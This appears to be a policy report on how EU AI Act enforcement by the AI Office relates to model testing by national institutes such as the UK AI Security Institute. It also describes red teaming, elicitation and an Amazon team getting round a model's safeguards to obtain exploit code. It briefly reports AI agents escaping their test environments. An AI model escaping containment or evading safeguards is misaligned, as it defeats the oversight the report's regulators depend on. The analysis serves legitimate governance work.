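# Dividing AI model testing and legal enforcement between national institutes and the EU AI Office

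## What evaluating a frontier model involves and which bodies do it

In Europe, finding out whether a new AI model is dangerous and doing something about it are mostly jobs for different bodies. National governments have set up specialist institutes, Britain's being the best known, which test the most capable models but cannot order a developer to change or withdraw one. The European Commission can, and its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different kinds of task) under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

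Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Developers train a model on a huge body of data rather than programming its abilities individually, so they have to discover those abilities afterwards. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A government may want to know whether a new model would help someone break into the computers that run a power grid. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's testers approach such questions.

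Testers begin by writing out a route to harm that specifies who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which missing skill the model would supply. Amateurs and professionals need different help, so if the concern is amateurs, the test questions should resemble the ones amateurs would ask. The institute suggests taking these from recorded conversations. This stage uses hardly any computing, but it needs people who know the field of harm. It also often needs highly sensitive information about particular attack routes and the groups interested in them, which is a strong argument for having a state body do it.

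The AI Security Institute wants each written question to be relevant to the risk being tested, take the user's perspective, be clear, and show whether the model can handle problems it has not met before. For cyber threats, the institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets a set of software tools and has to find a marker hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these exercises. Open-ended answers are harder to score. Experts write a marking guide, a second AI model applies it, and testers calibrate the second model's marking against human graders' scores.

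Two other methods depend more on people. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift study, testers measure whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Nobody can safely test a real catastrophe, so testers often have to use proxies, and somebody then has to show that those proxies resemble the real danger.

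Testers then need access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release. They cannot assess everything that matters from the public version, because it refuses dangerous requests. The institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

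*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts external testers' access to a model into three grades. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including to the network's internal activity and to fine-tuning. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also makes leaks of company secrets more likely and takes up the developer's staff time.

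Internally, the UK institute divides its staff into groups with lists of named members, gives each group access only to the information it needs, and assigns code names to each major company and each pre-release test. In its account of these measures, the institute does not specify a level of security clearance.

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act through a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock et al.), at most a quarter of that time.

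Once testers have access to a model, they try to draw out everything it can do, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model a command line or internet access, have it produce many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise each other. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training computation. Without elicitation, testers may report that a model is safe when a patient attacker would find that it isn't.

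Elicitation also adds computing costs. Evaluators usually cap how much computation a model may use on a task, and in a later post the AI Security Institute reports that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. Testers can also overestimate a model's capability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. This work requires skilled evaluators, and the code lists a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field as indicative qualifications.

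A model's raw score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models first matched the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later beat it by up to 60%. It also reports that in 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience. Human baselines are expensive and need careful design, since testers must recruit people with the right level of skill, decide whether they may use the internet and for how long, and check that they are actually trying.

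Interpreting the results is the last step and the least settled. A model beating experts on written questions does not show that a novice could use it to carry out an attack, and the institute itself warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. It therefore planned its testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual work, and a large jump in capability leads to several weeks of full red teaming, perhaps with an uplift study. The plan's weakness is that if the automated tests miss something, nobody runs the longer ones. In 2024 the institute said the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify any system as safe.

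### Measuring, judging and compelling

An evaluation produces a finding about a model. This report distinguishes three functions: *measuring* what the model can do, *judging* whether the resulting risk is acceptable, and *compelling* a developer to act by using legal authority. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the safeguards around the model, who will use it, its benefits, and how much danger a society is willing to bear.

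In June 2026, researchers at one company tested another company's model, and a government acted on their findings. Anthropic released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got round its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

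The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old safeguards and improved ones, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the relaxation. Amazon and CAISI did the testing, while the government judged the risk and imposed the controls. Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but considered it minor, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. More testing would not necessarily have ended that disagreement.

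In the EU, the developer is the first to measure and judge its model's risks. Under the code, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out in full, a company analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it wrote itself, and reports to the AI Office. An outside body that wants to check must repeat some of the measurements or rely on the company's account.

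*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The letter is advocacy, but the Commission's recent experience gives it some support. In early November 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing either. In those cases, the AI Office can learn less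 by questioning them.

### The bodies and where they came from

The national institutes date from November 2023. The UK government had created a Foundation Model Taskforce that April, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute, also in November, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government bodies that focus on evaluation and have no regulatory powers. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and CAISI has succeeded the US institute.

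Other governments copied the idea. Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Kenya and France, an EU member, joined the international network of institutes as founding members. Germany has since set up an institute too, according to an opinion piece by Marta Granados Hernández for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She ranks the British institute first in the group and says it was the only one outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos to assess its safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. She concedes that it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

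The Commission created the AI Office at almost the same time as the institutes, a few months before the AI Act entered into force. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) gives the date of the decision as 24 January 2024. The Office has no legal personality of its own, so its formal decisions are the Commission's. It resembled the institutes in some ways: it had a unit for AI safety, planned to evaluate models, and represented the EU in their network. But the institutes could only advise and publish, whereas the AI Office was part of the Commission, which would enforce a statute. Araujo and colleagues slightly overstate the Office's role when they write that it regulates the whole European AI market.

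Much of that market falls to the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. A system is a product built on a model, such as a tool for sorting job applications. Under the split Mondaq describes, the AI Office handles the models, systems that a model's own developer builds on it, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority may therefore be the first to see harm from a product but have no power over the underlying model.

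ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states and EU institutions and prepares certification schemes for digital products. It does not supervise model developers, but its work is relevant because the code requires them to assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, among other dangers.

The remaining evaluators are private. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises in whether models can act and copy themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research in London tests for deception and scheming. Developers invite them to test models, much as they invite the national institutes. The code now requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless an exception applies, for instance when a model is no riskier than one already assessed. Who counts as qualified and independent is still under discussion. The AI Office held a workshop on this and published the results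 as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It has also asked experts about embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*.

### Which models the law treats as a systemic risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: chemical,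 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the category if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also enters if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

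Proving high-impact capabilities model by model would be slow, so the Act adds a presumption, which developers can contest. A model counts as having them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, single arithmetic steps, in total. A common approximation puts training computation at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). By that rule a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, lands just above the line:

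6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

The category and the threshold are both still in force, and the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25. Amendments to the Act took effect that day, but they left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

The threshold may need updating. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed when they wrote it that 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can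 change the threshold by delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

Training computation is a rough proxy for danger. The UK institute used a similar proxy to choose which models to test and admitted that it could miss some. If good elicitation improves performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, as the results suggest, a model trained with a fifth of the threshold amount could perform like one trained at the threshold. A model that passed the threshold two years ago may now be far behind the frontier while its provider still has the full set of duties, including reports that AI Office staff have to read.

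## The Commission's legal powers over model developers and what stays with the member states

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models against the companies that put them on the EU market. Article 88(1) gives it "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (full text in RGPD's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*).

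Chapter V sets out the duties of model developers, whom the Act calls providers. Under Article 53, they must document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to providers in third countries if they place a model on the EU market, under Article 2 as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

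Recital 162, in the Act's preamble, says enforcement is centralised to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level" (SpringLex). The same model reaches all 27 member states at once. If each state enforced the rules separately, each would need its own specialists and secure computing, and a developer might have to hand its secrets to 27 regulators and then receive conflicting orders from them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection cases. If the AI Office is slow, however, national regulators cannot enforce Chapter V duties in its place and can only ask the Commission to act.

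Member states supervise most AI systems. Their market surveillance authorities investigate products on their own territory and handle complaints and incident reports. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans, found that a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline, 13 of the 27 states had not announced which authorities would do this. The 14 with visible plans mostly gave the job to existing regulators, often to several. Each member state also has one representative on the European AI Board, which advises on model supervision but does not enforce the rules.

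### Requests for information and dialogue

The Commission's mildest formal power is to demand information from a provider. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may require the documents that the provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to check whether the provider complies with the Act. It doesn't have to suspect an infringement first. In its request, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

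Article 91 sets no standard deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets a provider ask for more time before a deadline runs out. The Commission then considers whether the provider has good reasons and whether the delay would harm the investigation. A provider that wants to stall therefore has to justify each extension, but every exchange of letters still takes weeks, during which people are using the model.

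Incomplete answers are a bigger problem. The Commission can fine a company for giving one, but only if it can tell that something is missing. For a technical question about a frontier model, that requires staff who know what a complete answer would include. A company can also tell the Commission everything it knows and still leave the question open, because it hasn't run the test that would answer it.

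The AI Office may start what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a company before formally requesting information, access or changes to a model. If the Office is considering an evaluation, it can use the dialogue to ask about the company's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. Articles 91 to 93 set no time limit for these talks and no penalty for refusing them.

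In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice". It has held these dialogues since the duties began in August 2025, and it expected to continue or intensify them after August 2026. It keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient.

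There is a reasonable case for this. An engineer can explain a safeguard in an afternoon, while a formal exchange about it may take months, and a company may volunteer more if it doesn't expect its words to be used in a case against it. But outsiders can't see whether the talks change anything. Christoph warns that if they yield only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them. He also notes that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that signed the code of practice, while others can expect more information requests. Meta is the most prominent large developer that has not signed.

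### Evaluating a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the provider's answers to the Office's information requests were insufficient. It may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk category to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

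The Office must try an information request before it checks a model for compliance, which fits Christoph's account of the Commission's powers as a sequence of escalating steps. That account doesn't fit systemic risk, where Article 92 requires no earlier request and the words "in particular" mean that the Office need not wait for the panel either. If a serious incident suggests that a model is dangerous, the Office could go straight to testing. In both cases it must consult the Board beforehand, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

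The AI Office carries out the evaluation, and the Commission makes the formal demand for access. Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and took effect on 10 August, goes much further than API access and source code.

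The regulation's list of what the Commission may request includes the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. This amounts to full white-box access on the scale that Charnock and colleagues use for external testing. The regulation doesn't mention the "helpful-only" versions that the UK institute asks for, but if a developer's staff can use such a version, the Commission has a basis for requesting it too.

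Several provisions address ways a provider could formally comply while making the test useless. The Commission's decision can set minimum standards for speed and volume, which matters because some evaluations need thousands of long runs. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. A provider that could read the test questions would learn which dangers the Office was looking for, and might train the model to do well on those questions.

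The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and the decision must specify the components, the conditions and the deadline. A company could therefore challenge a demand for its weights if the Office could answer the same question through an API. It is unclear how a court would rule.

#### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to test models instead of using its own staff. Its implementing regulation lets it publish a call for expressions of interest and choose from the applicants, draw up a standing list and pick from it later, contract experts under the EU's financial rules, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel.

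When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, personnel or resources, any earlier appointments as its evaluator, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. These include contracts with competitors of the company whose model is being tested. The people who know best how to evaluate frontier models have often learned by working with developers. METR and Apollo Research test at developers' invitation, so the Commission would have to examine their agreements before appointing them. Under the regulation, such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission could still appoint either organisation after weighing them, though a developer could object.

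A provider that objects to an expert may send the Commission reasoned observations, but the regulation doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them. The Commission may end the expert's appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, if the expert's circumstances change, or if the expert stops protecting confidential information adequately. The Commission must also assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them. This check may exclude small research groups from evaluations that involve model weights, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards.

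#### Models that are not yet on the market

A developer doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model, and Article 92 doesn't set a time for the Office to test it beforehand. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission may well learn of a model before the public does. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could use that exclusion to resist a demand for access to a model it is still testing.

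The Commission could answer that Article 55 is meant to control risks before release, and that the code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, includes risk assessment at that stage. The dispute would matter most for a model that a company uses only internally, because it might never reach the market.

### Requiring changes or withdrawal

The Commission's strongest powers over a model are in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where it is necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a provider

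- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The first item on the list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a developer skips the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, the Commission cannot use this first power, which covers only Articles 53 and 54. It can request mitigation measures, but only after its own evaluation has found enough evidence to support a serious concern. It can also fine the developer for the breach, but a fine does not change the model.

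The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition, so as worded, the Commission could use it without an evaluation. But the developer could then argue in court that it was disproportionate to use the harshest measure just because a milder one was unavailable. For the most dangerous models, the Commission therefore normally needs an evaluation before it can require a developer to make the model safer. If the AI Office can't carry out a convincing evaluation, or find somebody who can, it loses the milder power as well as a source of information.

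Article 93 also depends on the developer's cooperation, because the Commission can't switch a model off itself. It requests a measure, and a company that does not comply risks a fine. Withdrawal is feasible where users reach the model through the developer's servers, but if the developer has published the weights, a recall can't retrieve the copies people already have.

#### Urgent cases

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Article 93 does not include this power. The Commission may use it only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. Evidence that a model is dangerous is therefore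 not enough if its developer has followed the rules.

This power to keep a model off the market is the closest thing the Commission has to an emergency brake, but its legal basis is uncertain. The Act lets the Commission write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for evaluations and fines. If the Commission blocked a model, the developer could argue that the power to do so is neither a detailed arrangement nor a procedural safeguard, and that Parliament and the Council would have had to grant it in the Act itself. The Commission could reply that proceedings about urgent dangers would be of little use if the damage occurred before they ended.

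#### Commitments

During a structured dialogue about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model may also offer commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission may make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

Both parties save time, and the Commission avoids having to prove an infringement. It still has to judge whether the promised safeguards will work, which again takes technical skill. If the developer breaks its word, the Commission may reopen the case, but it is less clear whether it can fine the developer for that alone. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure the Commission requested under Article 93, and a promise the company volunteered is arguably not such a measure.

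### Fines

A fine is the usual sanction behind all of these powers. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, supplied false, incomplete or no information in response to a request, failed to take a measure the Commission requested, or withheld access to its model for an evaluation.

Article 101 caps fines on all four grounds at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives the same figures for most infringements but a lower maximum, 1% or EUR 7.5 million, for refusing information or access, which Article 101 does not contain. The smaller figures come from Article 99(5), which deals with false information given to authorities and testing bodies in cases about AI systems, and this probably explains the confusion. Under the lower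 tier, a large developer with something to hide could have refused access and risked only a third of the fine that Article 101 allows.

Two invented developers show how the ceiling works. The first has a turnover of EUR 20 billion:

0.03 × EUR 20 billion = EUR 600 million

This is above EUR 15 million, so the maximum fine is EUR 600 million. The second has a turnover of EUR 300 million:

0.03 × EUR 300 million = EUR 9 million

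Here the fixed amount is higher, so the maximum fine is EUR 15 million, which is 5% of the company's turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is relative to its turnover, and a start-up with no revenue could still be fined EUR 15 million. When setting a fine within these limits, the Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and of any commitments the company made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

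Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

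The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information or access, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total. For a refusal that ended in September 2026, the Commission would normally have to impose the fine by September 2036. Time during which a Commission decision is before the Court doesn't count towards the limit.

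The hardest case for these rules would be a large developer that refused outright to give the Commission access. The Commission could fine it once after completing the procedure, and could presumably then make a new demand and start again. A penalty that grew each day would put more pressure on the developer. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in explaining how to set the amount, and the limitation rules mention them too. But the sentence that gives the Commission its power to penalise developers covers only fines, so a developer could contest a daily penalty.

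Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The extra time makes little difference at the frontier, where developers have since replaced most of those models.

### What the 2026 amendments moved to Brussels

The Act originally gave the AI Office a smaller role in supervising AI systems. The earlier wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, gave the Office power to supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model, but did not describe that power as exclusive.

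The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending several EU acts, changed this. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for such systems, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. It is also solely responsible for AI systems that form part of an online platform or search engine officially designated as very large under EU platform law. The new division has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

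| AI system | Supervisor of the company that provides it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| A tool for sorting job applications that an unrelated firm builds on that model | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A safety component for a power grid, from the model's own developer | National authority |

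The last row is one of the exceptions in the European Commission's *Article 75*. National authorities keep systems that share a developer with their model if the systems

- relate to products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices;
- serve critical infrastructure;
- come from law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions, within limits that Article 74 sets;
- serve the administration of justice.

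According to the amending law, specialised regulators already supervise some of these sectors. Under Article 75, the exceptions apply only to the same-developer rule, not to systems in very large platforms and search engines.

If a company uses a chatbot that it did not make, the national authority supervises the company's use of it, while the AI Office supervises the maker. Both could therefore investigate the same harmful event, with the AI Office examining the model and the product, and the national authority examining how an employer used it. National authorities can pass their suspicions to the AI Office, but they can't decide cases about the maker's own conduct.

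For now, national market surveillance authorities have less to enforce than this division suggests. The amendments postponed most duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the authorities mostly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

#### Stronger tools for products than for models

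The amendments gave the AI Office powers over the AI systems it supervises that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the investigation is needed.

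The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to make a company submit to an investigation or obey a decision, up to 5% of average daily turnover on the usual reading of the formula. For the hypothetical developer with turnover of EUR 20 billion, average daily turnover is about EUR 55 million, so the maximum would be around EUR 2.7 million a day. Breaking a binding commitment is expressly a ground for a fine here, whereas for models this is in doubt.

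As a result, the AI Office can search a developer's Paris or Dublin office when investigating its chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no equivalent power over the model that runs the chatbot. The chatbot and the model are hard to separate in practice. The Office may use what it collects in a system investigation "only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act. On that wording, evidence from a search about a chatbot could support a case about its model. A developer would probably object that the Office had used a product inspection to avoid the limits on its model powers.

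The power to enter premises applies only within the EU, so it does not cover an office in San Francisco. Most frontier developers do their research outside the EU.

The amendments also allow the AI Office to appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities to help it supervise these systems, if the authority concerned agrees. Article 92 has no equivalent provision for models. It allows the Commission to appoint "independent experts" to evaluate a model, but neither the article nor the implementing regulation specifies whether a state testing institute can be one. The regulation covers experts' ties to AI companies but not their ties to a government. A national institute that wanted to run such an evaluation would therefore have to use a procedure that the Commission wrote mainly for private experts.

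### National security

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which ranks above the AI Act, leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Under Article 2(3) of the Act, the Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whichever body they choose to exercise them. It also does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

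Because of the word "exclusively", a targeting system built for an army is outside the Act, but a chatbot on general sale is covered even if soldiers also use it. The army's own use of the chatbot may still be outside the Act. The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a developer supplies only to a defence ministry.

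Evaluations of dangerous capabilities fall close to this boundary. The code of practice lists cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons as systemic risks, and intelligence services also deal with these threats every day. When the AI Office tests whether a commercial model could help somebody make a pathogen, it is investigating the risk of a product on the EU market. A government agency could ask the same model the same questions, and perhaps get the same results, but its purpose would be to protect national security by learning what terrorists might soon be able to do.

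In its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, on the retention of telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. EU law applied where the state placed duties on private companies, and only national law applied where the state's own services acted directly without placing such duties. If a court applied the same reasoning to AI models, a developer could not refuse the AI Office access simply because its model had military uses, but an intelligence agency could test a model it had bought without asking the Commission.

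The analogy is less useful for questions about sharing information. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. A national agency could discover that a widely used model gives real help with attacking a power grid, then withhold the details from the AI Office because the test drew on classified knowledge of how such attacks work. The Commission would then have the power to act but lack the evidence, since in such a case Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern arising from the Commission's own evaluation.

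Conversely, a government might want to keep a model out of its country on security grounds after the AI Office had found that the developer complied with the Act. The government would rely on its Treaty powers, and the Commission on its exclusive authority over Chapter V and on single market rules. Article 88(1) recognises this problem by preserving the division of powers in the Treaties, but it doesn't resolve it.

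### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission presented the team that would use them. AP reported that the Commission had opened a tool for whistleblowers and reserved the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published the same day, lets companies that build on somebody else's model report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These companies have a reason to report breaches because they depend on the developer for information about the model, but they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they can't replace.

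The first formal requests followed within a month. Nair (2026), in *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown*, reported that the AI Office sent Article 91 requests to more than 30 providers on 29 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Nair gives no source for the date or the number, so both are tentative. There is better evidence that the Commission has begun to use its investigatory powers, because Mondaq published an analysis of their first use.

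Sending requests to so many companies at once looks like routine supervision rather than an investigation of one suspect, though it also gives the Office a lot of material to read. Christoph had recommended something similar in May. He argued that asking all the code's signatories how they were keeping their promises would set a baseline and expose gaps before they became accepted practice.

According to Nair, the AI Office had issued no fines by 3 September, but this means very little after one month. Giving a company the minimum time to reply would alone have taken three weeks, and Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against large platforms under the EU's platform law led to no fines in their first year. In early November the Commission was still asking questions, this time about the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped from their test environments.

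None of these accounts mentions an Article 92 evaluation, a measure under Article 93 or a fine on a model developer. They don't show whether the Commission had taken any of these steps by December. A lack of announcements wouldn't show that either, because Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish its requests, evaluations or measures. Article 101 requires it only to inform the Board of fines "as appropriate". However, for the AI systems it supervises, the Office must publish its decisions on infringements and binding commitments, including the names of the companies and any penalties.

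## National institutes that test models without enforcement powers

The Commission can now demand access to a frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested such models since 2023, still has to ask for access, as do the German, French and American institutes.

### Four ways to set up an institute

| Institute | Who runs it | Legal form | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Cabinet Office | Part of a government department | Testing models for serious security risks |
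| AISI Deutschland (Germany) | Interior and digital ministries, through two federal authorities | Undecided | Assessing what advanced models mean for Germany |
| INESIA (France) | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | No legal entity of its own | Joining up the evaluation work of four existing bodies |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Part of a federal agency | Testing and research with industry |

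When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it also described a narrower role for it. DSIT, the science ministry that then ran the institute, said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister at the time, said the institute's actual work wouldn't change.

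A prime minister can move the institute easily because it is part of a government department. Andy Burnham did so in July 2026, when he broke up the science ministry. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute went to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. In September Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, as the title of the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) suggests. The institute's findings can now reach the prime minister more directly, but one of its leaders also advises a team whose job includes promoting AI for economic growth.

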